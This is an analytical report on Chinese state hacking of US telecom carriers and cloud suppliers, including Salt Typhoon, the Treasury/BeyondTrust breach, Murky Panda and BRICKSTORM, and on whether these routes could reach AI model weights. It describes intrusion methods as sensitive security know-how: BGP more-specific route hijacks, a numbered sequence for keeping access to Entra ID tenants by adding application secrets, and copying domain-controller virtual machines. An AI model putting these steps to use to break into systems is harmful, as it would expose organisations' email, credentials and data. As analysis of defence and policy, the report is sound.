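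Fixing SS7 alone would not have kept Salt Typhoon out of American networks. Two former officials told Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, that the hackers had not used SS7 to get in, although one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance. By the FBI's dating, the campaign was already about three years old when CISA received the report. Standards that also covered routers and administrator accounts might have exposed the intrusions sooner, or at least limited what the hackers could reach with one stolen password.

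## Removing Salt Typhoon and regulating the carriers, 2024–2026

T-Mobile removed its intruders within days in November 2024, partly by cutting a cable. Removal was much harder for carriers where Salt Typhoon had spent months or years, and it is still unclear whether all of them have succeeded.

### How T-Mobile did it

T-Mobile began looking for signs of Salt Typhoon in the summer of 2024 and at first found none. That autumn its staff noticed someone exploring a few routers at the edge of the network. Jeff Simon, the company's chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that they had caught this within a "single-digit number of days". They traced it to a fixed-line provider that carried some of T-Mobile's traffic.

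Simon said the hackers had taken advantage of the way networks normally communicate, rather than exploiting a software flaw. He would not go into detail because he did not want the hackers to know what T-Mobile had learned. T-Mobile later said the hackers had impersonated a trusted router at the edge of its network, according to TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026). Outsiders still cannot reconstruct the attack from these accounts, or check T-Mobile's claim that the hackers reached no calls, voicemails or texts.

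On 27 November, Simon (2024) wrote in *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* that T-Mobile had quickly severed its connection to the provider, whose network he thought might still be compromised. SC Media later reported that he and three colleagues had gone to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. A piece of the cable now hangs in a frame at the company's headquarters, according to OODA Loop's *T-Mobile Cyber Staff Chopped Cable After Finding Chinese Hack*. The cable was probably the link to the provider, though neither account says so. Cutting a cable prevents an intruder who controls a router from reopening the connection through its settings.

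Simon could not say in 2024 whether the hackers were Salt Typhoon or a similar group. In its 2026 account, T-Mobile attributes the attempt to Salt Typhoon, but it has not published the evidence that led it to change its position.

### Why it was harder elsewhere

T-Mobile knew where the hackers had come in and had detailed logs of everything they did. The hackers had tried to reach less than 1% of its infrastructure. Simon said that a carrier that finds intruders after several years has great difficulty learning how they first got in, so it cannot be confident that it has evicted them. He had an obvious interest in making his company look good, and it had acknowledged eight data breaches between 2018 and early 2023. But his point about old intrusions fits what investigators found at other carriers, where the hackers had added accounts and opened extra ways into the routers.

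The size of the networks makes this worse. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, wrote to the heads of AT&T and Verizon that a full search would probably mean examining tens of thousands of devices, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands Answers from AT&T and Verizon on Chinese “Salt Typhoon” Hack*. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, if hackers have altered 40 routers and a carrier's check catches 99% of altered routers, the chance of catching all 40 is 0.99^40, or about 67%. The carrier then has about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one, which may be enough for the hackers to get back in.

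T-Mobile could also operate without the link it cut, but a carrier that disconnected a router serving thousands of customers would cut off their service. Disconnecting another provider's network also does not remove hackers from it. They may have stayed inside the fixed-line provider, with its links to other carriers intact.

### Contained or removed?

On 3 December 2024, about six months after the investigation began, senior American officials confirmed that the hackers were still inside carriers' networks. The officials had no timeline for removing them, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks*. An FBI official said the companies that had worked with the government longest were furthest along.

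Later that month AT&T and Verizon said their networks were secure. Cantwell was not convinced and later wrote in her letters that current and former government experts thought Salt Typhoon might still be active in American networks. In July 2025 the FBI's Brett Leatherman described the hackers as "largely contained" in the carriers' networks.

"Contained" is a weaker claim than "removed". It means the defenders believe the hackers cannot move around the network or take data out, but the hackers may still have a working password or a hidden account. If a carrier has misjudged where the hackers are, it has probably also misjudged whether it has contained them.

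The latest of these statements is from 19 February 2026, when Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, said the threat was "still very, very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). He was talking about Salt Typhoon and the rest of Chinese intelligence together, so his remark is poor evidence that the hackers remained in any particular carrier.

### Reported intrusions at Congress and the FBI

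Two further intrusions became public in early 2026. In January the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Salt Typhoon had got into email systems used by the staff of several House committees, including the one on China. The FBI declined to comment. It was unclear whether the hackers had read any lawmaker's own email.

In March the FBI confirmed that it had found and dealt with suspicious activity on its networks. News organisations reported that the affected system helped the bureau manage wiretaps and surveillance warrants, and that investigators suspected hackers linked to China. The FBI's initial statement confirmed neither point, and the press reports do not establish that Salt Typhoon was responsible. A list of the FBI's surveillance targets would interest whoever received the lists that Salt Typhoon took from carriers.

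### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a section of CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, required American carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. It also proposed requiring carriers to write a cybersecurity plan and certify every year that they were following it.

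The FCC withdrew both the ruling and the proposal on 20 November 2025 in a 2–1 vote. The Republican majority under Brendan Carr argued that the ruling rested on a misreading of the law and would have been ineffective. It preferred to work with the carriers, which had promised to install fixes faster, review who could access their systems, search for intruders and share what they found. Anna Gomez, a Democrat, dissented, arguing that voluntary promises were no substitute for enforceable rules and that the FCC had put nothing in the ruling's place.

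The majority had a reasonable legal case. The section of CALEA requires carriers to ensure that nobody intercepts communications on their premises without lawful authority. That plainly covers a hijacked wiretap system, but reading it as a duty to update every router is a stretch. No court ruled on the question.

The practical case for relying on promises is weaker. Machtinger said that the companies that engaged early with the government had been the most successful at limiting the damage, but those companies may simply have been better run. T-Mobile's history suggests that large penalties can help. A breach in 2021 exposed the data of more than 76 million people and led to a $500 million settlement. Simon said that the company had not widely used multi-factor login a few years before the 2024 attack, but required it for every employee by the time of the attack. One company's improvement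 after a settlement does not prove that the settlement caused it, but outsiders can more easily check whether a company has paid a penalty than whether it has kept a promise to update its routers.

### The end of the inquiry, and sanctions

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated the theft of Microsoft's signing key, opened an inquiry into Salt Typhoon in late 2024. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members, along with those of its other advisory committees, and the inquiry ended without a report.

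In the Microsoft case, the Board's questions led the company to admit that its published explanation of the theft was inaccurate. Nobody has questioned the carriers in the same way and published the answers, so the public record still relies heavily on what the carriers choose to disclose.

The Treasury's sanctions on Sichuan Juxinhe in January 2025 were the main direct penalty. They bar Americans from doing business with the company, which probably matters little to a contractor whose customers are Chinese intelligence agencies. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the United States had dropped plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon to avoid upsetting a trade truce with China.

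### Would publishing the 2022 study have helped?

The June 2022 study that CISA commissioned, and then withheld until 2026, warned that "US national networks can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world" and that few people understood this. Gallagher reported that Senator Ron Wyden's office received a briefing on the findings in 2023, but that CISA resisted pressure from Congress to publish them.

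Publishing the study in 2022 could have prevented the hacks, as Wyden claimed, only if Congress had then passed a law that went well beyond SS7, which the hackers did not use to get in, and the carriers had complied before they were breached. It could not have prevented any breach that happened before the study existed.

Congress has also moved slowly on the simpler problem of removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks. It first funded the removal programme in December 2020, but by June 2026 applicants had certified that the work was finished for only 53 of 126 priority applications, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing contests House Salt Typhoon report as Congress weighs a wider cleanup*. The comparison is imperfect because replacing equipment takes longer than changing passwords. Still, a standard that Congress began debating in late 2022 would probably have taken effect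 at most carriers too late to keep Salt Typhoon out.

Wyden's office knew of the findings before the hacks became public, but because the study was kept secret, it could not use the study itself to persuade other members of Congress. Customers might also have started encrypting their calls earlier if they had read it.

### How false routes divert traffic

The House of Representatives' committee on China has raised the concern that Chinese state-owned carriers could have helped Salt Typhoon by manipulating the routes that internet traffic takes.

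The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with its own number. A network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to. The neighbours add their own numbers and pass the announcement on, so a distant router receives a list of the networks traffic would cross. A router with several routes to the same block generally follows its owner's business preferences first, then picks the shortest path. But a route to a smaller block always takes priority over a route to a larger block that contains it.

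BGP has no built-in check that an announcement is true. If a bank owns a block of 512 addresses and a network in another country falsely announces that it can deliver to 256 of them, routers that accept the announcement will send all traffic for those 256 addresses abroad, even if the route is longer. The foreign network can discard the traffic, impersonate the bank, or copy the traffic and forward it. Forwarding it requires a route to the bank through networks that have not accepted the false announcement. If the traffic is encrypted, the copy mainly shows who contacted whom and when.

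Owners of internet addresses can publish a signed record of which network may announce them, and other networks can reject announcements that do not match it. This stops many false routes, but not those in which the hijacker falsely lists the real owner as the last network on the path.

An engineer's typing error can produce the same routing message as a spy's deliberate diversion. On 8 April 2010, China Telecom announced about 37,000 address blocks belonging to others, roughly 11% of all the blocks then in use, for about 18 minutes. People have argued about such incidents ever since. In 2018, researchers from the US Naval War College and Tel Aviv University published a paper on four diversions of traffic through China in 2016 and 2017. The Internet Governance Project's *The folly of treating routing hijacks as a national security problem* (2018) said that the paper explained hijacking well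 but that it encouraged governments to treat the running of the internet as a matter of national security.

### The equipment that never left

The House Select Committee on China subpoenaed China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom in April 2025 after all three had failed to cooperate voluntarily, according to its report *Stranger Pings* (2026). Committee staff interviewed eight of the companies' employees under oath in September 2025, and the committee published its findings on 4 August 2026.

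Between 2019 and 2022 the FCC had denied or revoked the three companies' licences to provide certain telecom services in the United States. The licence covers the sale of those services. Losing it did not oblige the companies to remove equipment, leave data centres or end private agreements with other networks, so they went on selling services that needed no licence. DiMolfetta summarised what they had kept:

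| US subsidiary | FCC action | Equipment and sites | Control from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile USA | Denied a licence, 2019 | 39 entries for network sites, across 27 facilities | Hong Kong approved orders; the subsidiary had no network engineers |
| China Telecom Americas | Lost its licence, 2021 | 10 network sites in seven metropolitan areas; about a quarter of its transmission hardware made by Huawei | Staff in Shanghai, Hong Kong or Beijing handled requests about international links |
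| China Unicom Americas | Lost its licence, 2022 | Equipment in about 10 data centres | Staff used the parent company's email and computer systems |

This is the strongest part of the committee's work because it comes largely from the companies' own records and sworn testimony. It shows that the parent companies had opportunities to watch or redirect traffic in the United States, but the committee relied on routing data to assess whether they used them.

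### 108,891 alleged hijacks

The committee counted 108,891 hijacks between January 2018 and May 2025 in which networks linked to carriers in China or Hong Kong announced American internet addresses without authorisation. The hijacks affected at least 477 American networks. The committee counted a hijack only if the false route lasted at least an hour, a second source confirmed it, and public records showed no plausible permission for it.

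Those filters are sensible, but the committee counted each observation of a false route separately, so one engineer's mistake covering 200 address blocks could presumably add 200 to the total of 108,891. That total averages about 228 per affected network and 40 a day, which looks more like a persistent routing problem than a series of spying operations. The committee says it does not consider every event deliberate, and that some may have been configuration errors or poor management.

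According to the committee, Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, and unnamed outside experts checked its analysis. This is useful support, but Cloudflare's data was also one of the sources for the count, so its confirmation is not fully independent, and the committee has not published the list of individual events. Cloudflare also checked whether the false routes existed, which provides little evidence of why they occurred.

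The committee also reported a "massive surge" of 1,305 hijacks in September 2024, when Salt Typhoon became public. That was only 7% above the monthly average of about 1,220, based on the committee's own total of 108,891 hijacks over 89 months. The committee dates more than 65,000 of those hijacks to after mid-October 2018, which implies that the earlier part of that year was exceptionally busy. The September 2024 figure was up to 60% above the later average of at least 820 a month. China Mobile's networks accounted for 49 of the September 2024 hijacks, close to their long-run monthly average of 47.

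### China Mobile and the Salt Typhoon servers

The committee's most specific claim about Salt Typhoon concerns 22–25 September 2024, just before the earliest news report it cites on the break-ins. The committee checked the routes to 58 blocks of IP addresses that CISA had linked to the hackers' servers, at eight-hour intervals. China Mobile International's network appeared on those routes at least 192 times. The committee argued that this helped keep the servers reachable while American defenders were trying to shut the hackers out.

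The committee counted 192 routes that included China Mobile but did not say how many it examined, so the number means little on its own. It checked each of 58 blocks three times a day for four days. From a single point on the internet, that would produce 696 routes, with China Mobile in about 28% of them. But public archives of routing data collect routes from many networks at once. With 50 observation points, there would be 34,800 routes, and 192 would be about 0.6% of them.

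Even 28% might be normal. Hackers often rent servers from hosting companies, and the committee found that China Mobile sold internet connections to several small hosting companies linked to China. If one of them relied on China Mobile, many routes to its customers would pass through China Mobile's network, whether or not those customers were hackers. A fair test would check how often China Mobile appeared on routes to other address blocks at the same hosting companies with no known link to hacking, but the committee reported no such comparison. Networks can usually reroute traffic if one carrier drops out, so the servers might well have stayed reachable without China Mobile.

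A second piece of evidence has a similar weakness. The committee found that routing announcements by China Telecom Americas and by Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company under US sanctions, tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.53 (where 1 would be a perfect match). But the two networks connect directly, and when one changes its routes, the other may have to pass on the change, so some correlation is to be expected. The committee described the period as four days, but the 145 fifteen-minute intervals it used cover only about 36 hours.

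The committee did not allege that China Mobile USA's employees knew about the hacking or took part, and it said that the routing patterns were not definitive proof that the company was responsible for the campaign. Its announcement used stronger language, describing an "infiltration and weaponization" of Americans' communications.

### China's reply and the next steps

China's embassy in Washington said the United States was overstretching the idea of national security to go after Chinese companies. The state-run Global Times published a longer response, *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), which quoted Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-run research organisation. Li said nobody had demonstrated a causal link between the carriers' connections and the attacks, and that published analyses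 describe the hackers using known flaws, stolen accounts and the American carriers' own routers.

Li is right about the missing causal link, but his other objections are weaker. He complained that the committee had supplied no routing records, but it reported routing data. He also complained that it had not given the companies a full opportunity to respond, but it had subpoenaed them and interviewed their staff. The article calls the committee's report "upcoming" and relies on a Bloomberg preview, so Li may not have read the report. The three carriers did not respond to DiMolfetta's questions. Employees of all three said under oath that they were unaware of the Typhoon campaigns, and The Record's *Chinese telcos maintain deep US presence despite Salt Typhoon links* reported that none would acknowledge having read the news about Salt Typhoon.

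The FCC had already proposed in April 2026 to stop American carriers from connecting with companies on its list of security risks unless it gave permission. The committee wants Congress to go further and let agencies remove equipment left in place after a company loses its licence. Chen cited a Reuters report that USTelecom, the American carriers' trade group, had opposed a ban on connecting with Chinese carriers. Marc Rogers, a telecoms security consultant, told DiMolfetta that he agreed with many of the committee's recommendations but that replacing so much equipment would be like "bulldozing an entire city and building a new one".

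A cheaper measure would be to require the Chinese carriers to keep traffic logs until the equipment is gone. China Telecom Americas keeps no records of its traffic flows, so when the committee asked a senior engineer about a 16-day burst of suspicious routes, he could not explain it. With these records, investigators could at least tell how much American traffic had followed a false route and where it went next. The parent company must not have access to the logs, because Chinese staff who can change the routes remotely might also be able to change the logs.

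## Silk Typhoon and stolen access to cloud customers, 2024–2026

Silk Typhoon first became known as Hafnium, a group that broke directly into its victims' email servers. From late 2020 it exploited flaws in Exchange Server, the mail software that organisations run on their own machines, and installed web shells so it could return. Microsoft disclosed the campaign in March 2021, but hundreds of the web shells were still on American computers at the end of that month. In April the US government announced a court-authorised clean-up of hundreds of machines, and in July it and its allies blamed China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) for the campaign, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. Greig (2026) reported in *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker* that, according to the FBI, Hafnium targeted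 over 60,000 American organisations and compromised more than 12,700. By late 2024 Silk Typhoon was also stealing credentials that suppliers' software used to access customers' systems.

### How a supplier gets in without a customer's password

Programs do much of the routine work between a cloud supplier and its customers, such as making backups or archiving email. A program can't approve a login on a phone, so it needs a different kind of credential from the ones people use.

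The simplest of these credentials is an API key. An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands that one program accepts from another, and the key is a long string of characters that the calling program sends to show it has permission. Often the receiving service checks nothing else, so a stolen copy works until somebody revokes the key.

Application identities are more complicated. In Entra ID, Microsoft's login directory for organisations, each organisation has its own section, called a tenant. CrowdStrike explains that a software supplier registers its application once, in its own tenant, and gives it a secret. Each customer has a separate account for the application, called a service principal, with permissions such as reading email. The supplier can log in to all of these accounts with that one secret, which resembles the credential reuse that the NCSC and its partners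 warned MSPs against. If, hypothetically, 300 companies used an application, a thief with its secret could enter all 300 tenants and do whatever each company had allowed the application to do.

Many organisations buy Microsoft's cloud services through resellers, which can use delegated administrator rights to manage their customers' tenants. Under the older version of these rights, a reseller adds a technician to a group called Admin Agent in its own tenant. The technician then has the powers of a global administrator, the highest role in Entra ID, in every customer's tenant. The technician logs in at the reseller and needs no password from the customer. A newer version lets customers grant narrower rights.

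Privileged access management (PAM) products store an organisation's most powerful passwords in an encrypted vault. They can lend a password to an employee for a task or log in on the employee's behalf, so they need access to many of the organisation's most important machines. When the supplier runs the product as a cloud service, a thief who steals a key from it may gain some of that access.

### The Treasury breach

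BeyondTrust, an American privileged access management company, also sells Remote Support, a service that lets a help desk control an employee's computer over the internet. The US Treasury used it for staff in its Departmental Offices, where the department's leaders work.

BeyondTrust traced the breach to a zero-day in another company's application, which BeyondTrust did not name, according to The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025). The hackers used the flaw to access a system in one of BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud accounts, and through it they obtained an API key. BeyondTrust ran Remote Support from a separate Amazon account, but the key worked there too. The hackers used it to reset passwords for accounts in 17 customers' copies of the service.

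These were local accounts, which exist only inside the application, so logging in to them would normally bypass the customer's central login service and any extra checks it makes.

BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity at one customer on 2 December 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reported. On 5 December it found that the hackers had reached several customers, and it revoked the key and suspended the affected copies. It alerted the Treasury on 8 December. In a letter to the Senate on 30 December, the Treasury Department (2024) said the hackers had used the key to override the service's security, control some workstations remotely and open unclassified documents.

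During its investigation, BeyondTrust also found two flaws in its products, and CISA listed both as exploited. According to SecurityWeek's *China Targeted Foreign Investment, Sanctions Offices in Treasury Hack*, the hackers apparently used one of them against the Treasury. The published summary of BeyondTrust's findings does not explain what part, if any, either flaw played.

Officials at first counted about 100 compromised computers. The Treasury later reported more than 400, with over 3,000 files accessed, according to Bleiberg and Tarabay (2025), in *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen’s Computer in Treasury Breach*. The hackers also obtained employees' usernames and passwords. They opened fewer than 50 files on Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's computer and got into the computers of two other senior officials, but did not reach the department's email or classified systems.

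The hackers concentrated on offices whose plans would interest Beijing. SecurityWeek relayed press reports that they had breached systems of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such investments for security risks, and had targeted the sanctions office, the Treasury Secretary's office and the Office of Financial Research. The files included policy drafts and travel plans, according to Bloomberg's *Computers of senior US Treasury leaders accessed in hack* (2025). In April 2024, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had warned in Beijing that the United States could sanction Chinese banks that financed trade supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, so even unclassified drafts about sanctions could have been valuable.

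Accounts differ on how careful the hackers were. Bloomberg's sources said the hackers lacked Salt Typhoon's stealth and took whatever they found on the hard drives. The Treasury reported that they worked outside normal hours to avoid detection. But they may simply have been working Chinese office hours, since 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Shanghai is 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. in Washington in winter.

The Treasury's letter blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group without naming it. According to Bleiberg and Tarabay, the department's later report identified the group as "Silk Typhoon and UNC5221" (UNC5221 is a Mandiant label). On 17 January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker it described as affiliated with the MSS, for his involvement. It did not say what he had done or how investigators had identified him. China's foreign ministry called the accusation of state involvement "unwarranted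 and groundless".

CISA found no sign that the breach had affected other federal agencies, but one of Bloomberg's sources said the victims included law firms and non-governmental organisations. Wally Adeyemo, the Treasury's deputy secretary, whose computer the hackers had entered, asked Congress for more power to oversee the financial industry's suppliers. He argued that these suppliers often did not have to meet the standards required of banks, according to The Record's *US sanctions hacker and company allegedly behind Treasury and telecom breaches*.

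### Microsoft's account of the wider campaign

In March 2025 Microsoft reported that Silk Typhoon had been using API keys and other credentials stolen from privileged access management companies, cloud application providers and cloud data management companies. It did not name these suppliers or say how many of their customers were affected. BeyondTrust may well have been one of the suppliers, since Microsoft also described hackers using an API key to reset an administrator account. However, the downstream customers Microsoft described were mostly state and local governments and IT companies.

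The hackers entered a customer's systems with a stolen key and used an administrator account to explore devices and collect data. They looked for material on US government policy, legal proceedings, law enforcement investigations and other subjects of interest to China. They also created extra user accounts and installed web shells, so revoking the stolen key might not have shut them out.

The hackers cleared the logs of their activity, so some customers, like many of APT10's victims, may never learn what the hackers took. Microsoft's description of the stolen data may be incomplete for the same reason.

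Silk Typhoon also moved from victims' office networks into their cloud accounts. Its targets included Entra Connect servers, which synchronise an organisation's internal user directory with its cloud directory. An intruder who controls such a server may be able to gain higher privileges in both the office network and the cloud.

In other cases the hackers found an application that already had permission to read the organisation's email and added their own password to it. If a company used an application to archive its employees' mail, for example, the hackers could read that mail through the application. They could still do so after the company made all its employees change their passwords, because the application's passwords are separate.

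The hackers sometimes created new applications instead, with names that resembled Office 365 services. They used these identities to copy email and files from Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint. Microsoft also saw them compromise applications that serve several tenants, which could have let them move from one organisation to another.

Microsoft said it had not observed Silk Typhoon "directly targeting Microsoft cloud services". This is consistent with the thefts, because the hackers could use valid credentials, which the cloud was designed to accept. Storm-0558, by contrast, had forged its tokens with a Microsoft key. The distinction matters for deciding who has to fix the problem, but it made little difference to a customer whose email the hackers copied from Microsoft's servers. Microsoft has an interest in making this distinction, and its statement covers only what it had observed.

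### The Murky Panda cases

CrowdStrike's *MURKY PANDA* (August 2025) describes how hackers moved from particular suppliers' systems into those of their customers. CrowdStrike says the hackers' activity "aligns with" what others call Silk Typhoon. It does not name the companies involved.

In at least two cases, Murky Panda used zero-days to enter the cloud systems of companies that provide software over the internet, known as software as a service. The hackers then studied how each supplier's software connected to its customers. At least one supplier managed those connections through Entra ID. CrowdStrike concluded that the hackers had "almost certainly" obtained the secret for that supplier's application, which they used to log in to customers' tenants as the application and read email.

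This would have been hard for customers to notice, because they had approved the application and the login used its real secret. To spot a login from an unfamiliar network, or the application opening mailboxes it did not normally open, a customer would have needed to keep the relevant logs and know what was normal.

In another case the hackers took over an account in the Admin Agent group at a Microsoft reseller. This gave them global administrator rights in the tenants of all the customers that had delegated such rights. They then proceeded as follows in one customer's tenant:

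1. They created a temporary user and added it to several existing groups, one of which had the right to manage applications.
2. They used that right to add their own secrets to applications the customer already had.
3. They logged in as those applications, some of which could read email.
4. At least one application could itself add secrets to others, which gave the hackers another way to keep their access.

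By the end, the hackers no longer depended on the reseller, because the secrets they had added would still have worked even if the customer had cancelled the reseller's rights and deleted the temporary user.

CrowdStrike describes the hackers creating a user at only one of the reseller's customers. The hackers may have targeted customers selectively, or investigators may not have been able to see everything they did. CrowdStrike says few groups use this method and that organisations monitor for it less than for more common kinds of break-in.

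APT10 had exploited the same trust in its Cloud Hopper campaign by logging in to customers' machines with MSP technicians' passwords. Silk Typhoon differed mainly in the kind of credential it used, often keys and secrets that belong to software. In the reseller case, the attackers began much as APT10 had, with a stolen staff account, and only later used application secrets.

### BRICKSTORM

From March 2025, investigators at Google's Mandiant found a backdoor called BRICKSTORM at American law firms, technology companies, software-as-a-service providers and companies that run business processes for other organisations. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hackers had gone undetected for an average of 393 days. In many cases, the records that might have shown how they got in no longer existed. The average leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, which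 may have lasted longer.

The hackers stayed hidden largely by targeting machines that cannot run ordinary security software. These were network appliances, such as the edge devices that other groups have attacked, and the VMware systems that run companies' virtual machines. Security teams often leave such appliances out of their inventories and do not collect their logs centrally.

In several cases the hackers put BRICKSTORM on a network appliance and then logged in to vCenter, the console that controls a company's VMware virtual machines, with a valid password that the malware had probably captured. vCenter can copy a whole virtual machine, and in at least two cases the hackers copied machines that held passwords, such as domain controllers. They did not switch the copy on, so its security software never ran, but they could still read the files on its disk and take the password database.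 A log from one victim shows them copying a domain controller in less than five minutes and deleting the copy 24 minutes later.

The hackers also targeted privileged access management (PAM) products. At one victim, they repeatedly entered a server running Delinea's Secret Server, a password vault, and left traces consistent with a tool that extracts and decrypts everything in it. At another, they installed BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun and set it to stay inactive until a date months away, so a search for suspicious connections alone would have missed that copy before that date.

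The hackers read email through Entra ID applications that could open any mailbox. They were interested in developers, system administrators, and people whose work bore on China's economic or intelligence interests. In multiple cases they also downloaded source code. Yoder and colleagues thought the code could help the hackers find new zero-days, and that access to a supplier could give them a route to its customers. These are reasonable inferences about why the hackers chose such companies, but the Murky Panda cases are stronger evidence that hackers entered customers' systems.

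### Are BRICKSTORM's operators Silk Typhoon?

Google attributes BRICKSTORM to UNC5221 and closely related groups with suspected links to China. It does not currently consider UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon the same group, though it acknowledges that others have used the two names interchangeably.

CrowdStrike also tracks them separately. In December 2025 it linked BRICKSTORM to Warp Panda, which it introduced as a new group. It uses the name Murky Panda for the group that resembles Silk Typhoon.

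Microsoft's position is harder to determine. In its March 2025 account of Silk Typhoon, Microsoft does not mention BRICKSTORM, but it says the group exploited a zero-day in Ivanti's VPN product in January 2025. Hackread's *China-Linked Hackers Hit US Tech Firms with BRICKSTORM Malware* attributes the widespread exploitation of an Ivanti zero-day that month to UNC5221. Two groups may have used the same flaw, or Microsoft's label may cover some of the hackers that Google calls UNC5221.

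The Treasury's report used both names for the hackers behind its own breach. This is evidence that some investigators treat them as one group, but not that this group operated BRICKSTORM. Google and CrowdStrike both distinguish BRICKSTORM's operators from Silk Typhoon, so it is safer not to attribute these intrusions to Silk Typhoon. The similar methods do not prove that Silk Typhoon was responsible, because any group that wants a company's email could abuse an Entra ID application.

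### The criminal cases

The United States has charged at least four men it connects to Hafnium or Silk Typhoon.

| Accused | Allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Zewei | Hacked for the MSS's Shanghai bureau in 2020–2021 while working for a company called Shanghai Powerock | Extradited from Italy in April 2026; pleaded not guilty |
| Zhang Yu | Worked with Xu under the same bureau; director of the company Shanghai Firetech | Still at large in October 2026, when the State Department offered a $10 million reward |
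| Yin Kecheng | Belonged to Silk Typhoon | Charged in March 2025; not then in custody |
| Zhou Shuai | Belonged to Silk Typhoon | Charged in March 2025; not then in custody |

CyberScoop's *Silk Typhoon shifted to specifically targeting IT management companies* identifies both Yin and Zhou as alleged members of the group.

Xu's case has gone furthest. Italian police arrested him in Milan in July 2025, and Italy extradited him on 25 April 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (*Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy*). He appeared in court in Houston two days later on nine counts. His American lawyer said he had pleaded not guilty to all of them, according to TechCrunch (*Hacker who allegedly carried out cyberattacks for China is extradited to US*). China's foreign ministry criticised Italy for extraditing him, according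 to The Record (*Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US*).

The allegations against Xu are much more specific about the state's role than the 2018 charges against the two APT10 suspects, which did not describe any orders from the state. Prosecutors say Xu told an officer of the Shanghai bureau on about 19 February 2020 that he had broken into a Texas university's network, and that three days later the officer told him which Covid-19 researchers' mailboxes to open. They also accuse Xu and his associates of searching a law firm's stolen email for terms including "MSS" and "Chinese sources". Such searches could help Chinese intelligence find out what Americans knew about it and who was telling them.

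Even a conviction would not establish who stole BeyondTrust's key, because the charges cover only intrusions between February 2020 and June 2021.

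## Whether these routes reach firms that host AI workloads

Silk Typhoon got into cloud accounts using keys belonging to its victims' suppliers, and AI developers use many of the same kinds of supplier. Hackers have broken into several companies that host AI workloads, but no public case up to early December 2026 shows anyone using a carrier, cloud service or managed service provider to steal the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and someone who copies them can run the model without going through its developer.

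### Who holds which access

AI developers usually rent at least some of their computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has spread its work across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other providers, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Specialised providers also rent out GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. A provider may own its data centres or rent space in someone else's.

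The table shows what an intruder could reach by taking full control of each organisation, assuming the developer encrypts its stored files and its connections. The entries are inferences from how these services work.

| Who | Model weights | Training code | User prompts | Staff communications | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud or GPU provider | Yes, where the model runs | Yes, if kept or run there | Yes, where the model runs | Only if it also supplies the email or chat | Yes |
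| Data-centre operator | Only by tampering with machines and getting past encryption | Same as for weights | Same as for weights | Rarely | Yes |
| Carrier | Not from encrypted traffic | Not from encrypted traffic | Who connected and when, but not the content | Call records, ordinary calls and texts | Yes, by cutting connections |
| Outside support firm | If its account or key reaches them | If its account or key reaches it | If it handles logs or customer service | Yes, if it runs the office IT | Yes, for whatever it administers |

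Model weights are most seriously exposed at a cloud or GPU provider. The developer can encrypt the stored copy with its own key, but a GPU normally has to hold the weights unencrypted to compute with them. Someone who controls the layer beneath the developer's software could read them from memory while the model is running, unless the hardware keeps memory encrypted. Some GPU providers rent out whole machines without a shared software layer, but they usually still control a small management chip that can restart the machine and load other software.

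Prompts are exposed in the same place, because the model has to process them unencrypted. They are normally encrypted in transit, which the House committee on China did not mention when it warned that Chinese intelligence could see AI prompts crossing Chinese carriers' equipment.

The risk from an outside support firm depends on what the firm can access. An MSP that looks after office laptops has no direct route to the weights, but attackers who compromised it could capture the login of a researcher who has one. If they compromised a company that stores the developer's administrator passwords, they might be able to get into almost all of the developer's systems.

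### What each campaign could have reached

None of the earlier campaigns is known to have taken a frontier developer's model weights. This table lists what the same methods would probably yield if hackers used them against such a company.

| Campaign | Assets most plausibly in reach | Further steps to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hopper | Staff files, email and perhaps code | Find an account that can read the weights and pass any separate login to the computing cluster |
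| Call-record thefts | Staff contacts and movements | Choose a person to recruit or deceive, then start again |
| Volt Typhoon | Availability; administrators' logins | Get from network equipment to storage, and obtain the encryption keys |
| Storm-0558 | Staff email | Find an application that accepts the forged token and can also read the weights |
| Hijacked updates | A programmer's computer, with its code and passwords | Use those passwords to enter the cluster |
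| Salt Typhoon | Call records, some calls and texts, traffic patterns | Defeat the encryption, or use a carrier's link to break into the developer's network |
| Silk Typhoon | Email, shared files, source code | Find an application or password vault with rights to the weights |

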